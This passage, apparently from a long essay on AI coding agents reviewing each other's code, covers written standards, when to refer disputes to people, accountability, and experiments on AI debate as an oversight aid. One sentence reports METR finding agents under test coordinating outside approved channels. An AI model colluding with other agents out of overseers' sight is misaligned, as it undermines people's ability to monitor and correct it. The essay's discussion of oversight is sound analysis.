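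Written rules can supply some of this. Reimann describes Cloudflare's collection of more than 60 engineering standards, called the Codex (unrelated to OpenAI's product). Each standard separates what engineers must do from what they should do, and each subject area has an owner who approves changes. A newly approved standard produces only advice until a second decision allows it to block merges, so the company decides separately whether a rule is right and whether it is worth stopping work for.

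Over several months, Cloudflare's code reviewer flagged close to 230,000 departures from these standards and withheld approval because of almost 16,000 of them (7%). Reimann doesn't report how many of those findings were correct.

Standards like these suit lasting requirements. They are less help when two of them collide, because "must" doesn't indicate which of two obligations should give way. They also don't cover a promise that a salesperson made last week. For that, a project could keep a short, dated list of priorities where its agents can read it. The shop's might contain:

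- Gift cards have to ship by 1 December, because we have a contract with a retailer. Delete this line afterwards.
- Any defect that can charge a customer the wrong amount blocks a release, including the gift-card release.
- Fix any defect with at least a 1% chance of losing us $100,000 or more before smaller problems.

With this list, defect A goes ahead of defect B whether its probability is 1% or 2%, so the agents no longer need to argue about it. Gift cards go ahead of the other two tasks unless the hole in the login system falls under one of the list's other lines. The agents can rank these tasks because someone has already told them what matters, not because they have become better at judging it.

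Such files go out of date. Cloudflare found that if a team changes its testing tool but not its instructions, an agent will keep writing tests for the old tool. The company therefore has a reviewer that checks whether a major change requires new instructions. It also flags instruction files longer than 200 lines. An expired deadline would be harder to catch than an old tool, because a change to a contract doesn't show up in the code.

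*Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) used Claude models to infer a team's priorities from 4,176 past review comments and summaries by twelve reviewers, instead of having the team write them down. The models sorted the patterns into 67 themes and proposed 57 checks. They set aside another 16 norms as unsuitable to enforce automatically because code authors had pushed back on them. Only half of the reviewers had ever raised the most common architecture rule. An agent that enforced every pattern in those comments would impose preferences the team had never agreed on.

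Cate then had the models apply the checks to about 500 recent pull requests. They found around 700 issues, 71% of which nobody had flagged in review. But leaving them unflagged did little visible harm. Of 345 unflagged issues that the models could trace, 20 were followed by a fix to the same lines, compared with about 17 expected for other new code in the same pull requests. The follow-up lasted only two to 42 days and couldn't detect slower harm, such as code becoming harder to change. Still, a team could run the same comparison on its own history before letting an agent block merges over a rule.

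## Which decisions still need a person?

A person still needs to make the decision when a mistake would be hard to undo, when a project's goals conflict, or when neither agent can prove or refute a serious objection. Even developers who have stopped reading code keep some decisions for themselves. They disagree about how many to keep, and about whether they can make them well without looking at the code.

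### Three positions on human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human inspection. Monperrus says agents can find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep colleagues aware of changes, which is everything teams want from review. Replacing human inspection would free the 10–15% of working hours that developers at large organisations spend reviewing. He calls the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people approve it, a dead end because people can't keep up and so approve code that looks right and passes the tests.

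Under his proposal, agents would approve most bug fixes, small features and refactorings. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and code for which a named person must be legally accountable, so his position is narrower than the paper's title.

Monperrus presents no new data. He supports his claim that people approve agent-written code with little scrutiny by citing a 2015 paper about code review at Microsoft, which predates coding agents. He proposes requiring several independent reviewer agents to agree, to guard against missed defects, but different models make many of the same errors. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports that agents under test in July 2026 coordinated outside approved channels, so separate agents are not automatically independent checks.

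Bronsdon (2026) writes in *My Robot Army* that he has stopped reading code but still judges the evidence about it. He defines the task and its limits. One agent writes the change and runs the automated checks, and a model from a different family reviews it. A lead agent then verifies the findings, reruns everything on the exact final version and decides whether it is ready to merge. Questions that need judgement go to Bronsdon. He tells readers to work this way unless their code is critical infrastructure or could endanger lives. A company that sells memory for AI agents sponsors his newsletter, and he discloses that he has consulted for a firm that supplies one of the models he uses.

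In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Julien Danjou has a group of agents attack each of his pull requests from different directions. He doesn't trust any one of them, because they share a base model and its blind spots. But unlike an author, who has to get everything right, a reviewer only has to raise one problem worth a second look, so he expects a wide search to find more than a narrow one. He also relies on automated checks that he has written and read himself.

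Danjou then makes a final pass to check whether the change fits what his company knows but never wrote down. For example, a customer may have left because of an earlier version of the feature, or there may be an agreement not to touch a module before a release. He joins a review discussion only where another person has commented, since that suggests some unwritten context. On a project where only agents comment, he would lack that signal and have only the final pass to rely on. He admits that he can't cleanly prove the agents catch more than he would alone. The essay doesn't name his company, so readers can't tell from it whether the company sells tools for this kind of work.

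### Where the positions part

Part of the disagreement is about whether tests capture what matters. In *Software 2.0*, a developer describes rarely reviewing the code an agent wrote for a parser, which breaks bash and PowerShell commands into their parts. The developer credits a narrow task, strong verification and quick feedback, and says that most projects lack these conditions. A parser's output for a given command is either right or wrong, so tests can check it, but a checkout page can pass every test and still break a promise that a salesperson made by phone.

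Monperrus allows for this by leaving to people the changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. But an agent can't easily recognise such a change, because the code doesn't show that a requirement is missing. The exception could cover far more changes than he suggests, and nobody would know which ones. Danjou thinks that connecting agents to tickets, design documents and incident records gives them many of the missing requirements, but never all of them.

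The positions also differ on how easily a project can reverse its errors. OpenAI's team could leave most human review until after the merge because corrections were quick. But reverting code doesn't always reverse its effects. The shop would still owe refunds to everyone its payment retry had charged twice, and it couldn't take back a sent email or a leaked password.

This is a weakness in sorting changes by type, as Monperrus does. The payment retry is a small feature, so he would let agents approve it. It is better to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, should catch it, as Osmani, Lunt and Wang of the Claude Code team do (quoted in Willison, 2026). Their product writes and reviews code, so they have an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one for any project.

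### Who answers for harm

Many reviewers want a person to take responsibility for agent-written code even when they don't object to the agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, nearly half of whom had reviewed more than 40 pull requests they considered largely AI-written. Before starting a detailed review of such a pull request, 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership.

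The respondents also said how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Refactoring that claims to leave behaviour alone | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
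| Login or other security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Very few would accept unexplained security code from anyone. The gap was largest for refactoring, where the author claims nothing else has changed and the tests may not be able to confirm it.

The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because respondents always rated the human-written changes first and the question about AI-written changes put more emphasis on a human explanation. The answers are also self-reported, and respondents may act differently when they have a long queue.

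Accountability can mean explaining a decision, repairing the damage or bearing the consequences. An agent may be able to do the first two, but it can't lose its job or pay damages. The responsible person doesn't have to read every line, since managers answer for work they haven't checked in detail. But they need the authority to stop a change and enough time to find out whether they should. Someone who approves sixty changes a day because a form requires a name may take the blame for a defect they had no real chance to prevent.

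Monperrus prefers ethical scrutiny during requirements writing and monitoring after release. That could work for a foreseeable harm, such as recording too much personal data. But it doesn't settle who is responsible when agents approve a harmful change that the requirements didn't mention.

### Which disputes to refer

The length of an argument is a poor guide to whether it needs a person. Two agents could spend five rounds on the name `n2` and agree immediately about a retry that charges customers twice. A project should instead refer questions by their content and consequences:

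- **The change could have effects that nobody can reverse.** Deleting customer records and sending a mass email are examples. A person should approve these even when the agents agree, because they may have missed the same problem.
- **The agents are pursuing goals that conflict.** The length of the payment timeout is an example. Once a person has chosen it, the choice should become a written rule.
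- **Neither agent can prove or refute a serious objection.** This applies only after they have tried the available tests.

Let *q* be the chance that a person will improve on the agents' decision, *H* the harm this would avoid, and *C* the cost of the person's time and the delay. A referral is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a person has a 5% chance of preventing a double charge that would cost the shop $20,000. Referring the decision to them is worth $1,000 on average, which easily justifies an hour's work. If they have a 30% chance of choosing a better variable name, worth perhaps $1, the referral is worth 30 cents. Some serious disputes aren't worth referring yet either. If the person knows no more than the agents and has no special authority over the outcome, their chance of improving it (*q*) will be close to zero, however much is at stake (*H*).

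Either agent should be able to refer a dispute to a person without the other's consent. Otherwise, a persuasive author agent could talk its reviewer out of referring it. An ordinary program should also refer any change that touches payments, permissions or deletion, whatever the agents think of it. Some of the survey's respondents suggested similar team rules. Of 171 usable suggestions, 15.2% involved sending risky changes to the person responsible for the affected area, and 33.3% involved providing evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration.

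### Does reading both sides help a person judge?

*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposed having AI systems argue in front of a judge so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. In the multi-agent debates described earlier, the debaters settled the answer themselves. Irving and his colleagues hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. In their experiments, as summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images more accurately.

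Recent experiments with human judges are moderately encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. About half of the people began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

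The debate group's gain is statistically significant, but its score rose only from below chance to slightly above it. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that group, too few to show that its final score of 57.6% is better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the other group, so it had more room to improve.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. According to Carro and colleagues, these human judges gained less from debate than the judges in their own study, though they also started from a higher level.

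Model judges benefit less reliably. In Carro's experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. A coordinating agent that reads both sides of a dispute may therefore decide worse than if it had read only the question.

Elasky and colleagues tested a setup closer to code review. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, the same model then acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five model pairings tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points over its score when the judge was given only the solver's defence, although a simpler prompt halved one of those gains. The score is the average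 of the F1 values for correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from better recognition of incorrect solutions.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and people may behave differently, but the result suggests that a second opinion can replace a judge's own checking.

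Later rounds of argument made almost no difference to the verdicts. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first response agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full exchange. If people respond similarly, the person settling a dispute in code review needs the change, the main objection and a way to check that objection, but not five rounds of replies.

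None of these experiments tested disputes about priorities. Still, reading both sides of an argument over the timeout might help a person notice a drawback they had overlooked.

### What the person should see

A referral should ask one question and separate what the agents have checked from what they only believe. Suppose neither agent has permission to open the shop's shared payment module. The referral might read:

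- Should we merge automatic payment retries before we know whether they can charge a customer twice?
- The author agent says that the shared module reuses the same key for every attempt. It has not seen the code.
- The reviewer agent says that a new key for each attempt would cause double charges. It hasn't seen the code either.
- The existing tests don't cover a connection that drops after the provider has taken the money.
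- If we merge and the reviewer is right, some customers will pay twice. If we wait, customers will keep seeing an error when the network fails.
- The change stays unmerged until somebody answers.

The best response here is to give an agent access to the module, or to ask someone who knows it. The form should also offer "I can't tell", because having only "approve" and "reject" would push the person into guessing. When Carro and colleagues pooled two groups of human judges, 61.3% of all their answers after debate were right. Among the 27.6% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right.

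### Too many referrals

The more changes are referred to a person, the less attention that person can give each one. Suppose someone at the shop has two hours a day for referrals, and six of the day's changes are harmful. With eight well-chosen referrals, they can spend 15 minutes on each. If four of the eight are harmful and they catch 80% of those, the shop stops about three harmful changes. With 60 referrals, they have two minutes for each. Even if those include all six harmful changes, the shop stops only about one if the person catches 20% of them.

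People also learn from experience to approve. If only one referral in twenty needs a different decision, someone who approves everything will be right 95% of the time and finish sooner. Monperrus may well be right that human approval becomes a formality under these conditions, but he doesn't measure how often this happens. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) among the effects on reviewers that still need study.

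A project can measure how carefully people review changes by occasionally adding one with a known defect to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents it from merging. If people approve most of these defective changes, the project should refer fewer disputes to them or give them more time. The overall approval rate isn't enough to detect careless review, because it will be high whether people are checking good changes carefully or not checking at all.

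### Before merging, after merging or in advance

Of the three arrangements, only approval before merging lets a person stop a particular harmful change before it takes effect. In *Building in Public*, the developer approves every requirements document and technical specification before an agent writes code, and never lets the agent merge its own work. This gives one person control over what gets built and what gets merged, but the project can move only as fast as that person can read. Approval before merging makes the most sense for changes with irreversible effects.

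Sampling after merging takes much less of a person's time and doesn't delay work, but it mainly measures how well the process works. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, 20 of which are defective, and a person inspects 100 at random. Even a perfect inspector would find only two of the defects on average, and would have about a 12% chance of finding none. The other 18 or so would stay in the product until something else exposed them. Sampling therefore suits changes that are easy to undo. It can also uncover mistakes the agents agreed on, because it doesn't depend on either of them objecting.

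By setting rules in advance, people can make their decisions before there is any code to argue about. *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI research team at the communications company Infobip does this. A person works closely with the agent on research and planning, then defines tasks, each with a goal, the relevant code, acceptance criteria and a method of checking. The agent can carry out the tasks under supervision or by itself. If a task is badly defined, the person rewrites the definition instead of patching the code.

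The team's reason is that a mistake in the research spreads into the plan and then into the code, where correcting it tends to leave the code bloated and fragile. A person who decides at the outset that payment retries must never charge twice gives both agents a rule to test. But if a rule is bad, the agents may apply it to many changes before anyone notices. Kapetanovic and colleagues also say there is no established way to measure whether a workflow like theirs produces better results than simply handing the work to an agent.

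The shop could use all three. It could write down the rule about double charges, have a person approve any change to the payment code, and review a sample of the other changes after they merge. If the same kind of mistake keeps appearing in the samples, the shop can write a rule against it or start checking that kind of change before it merges.
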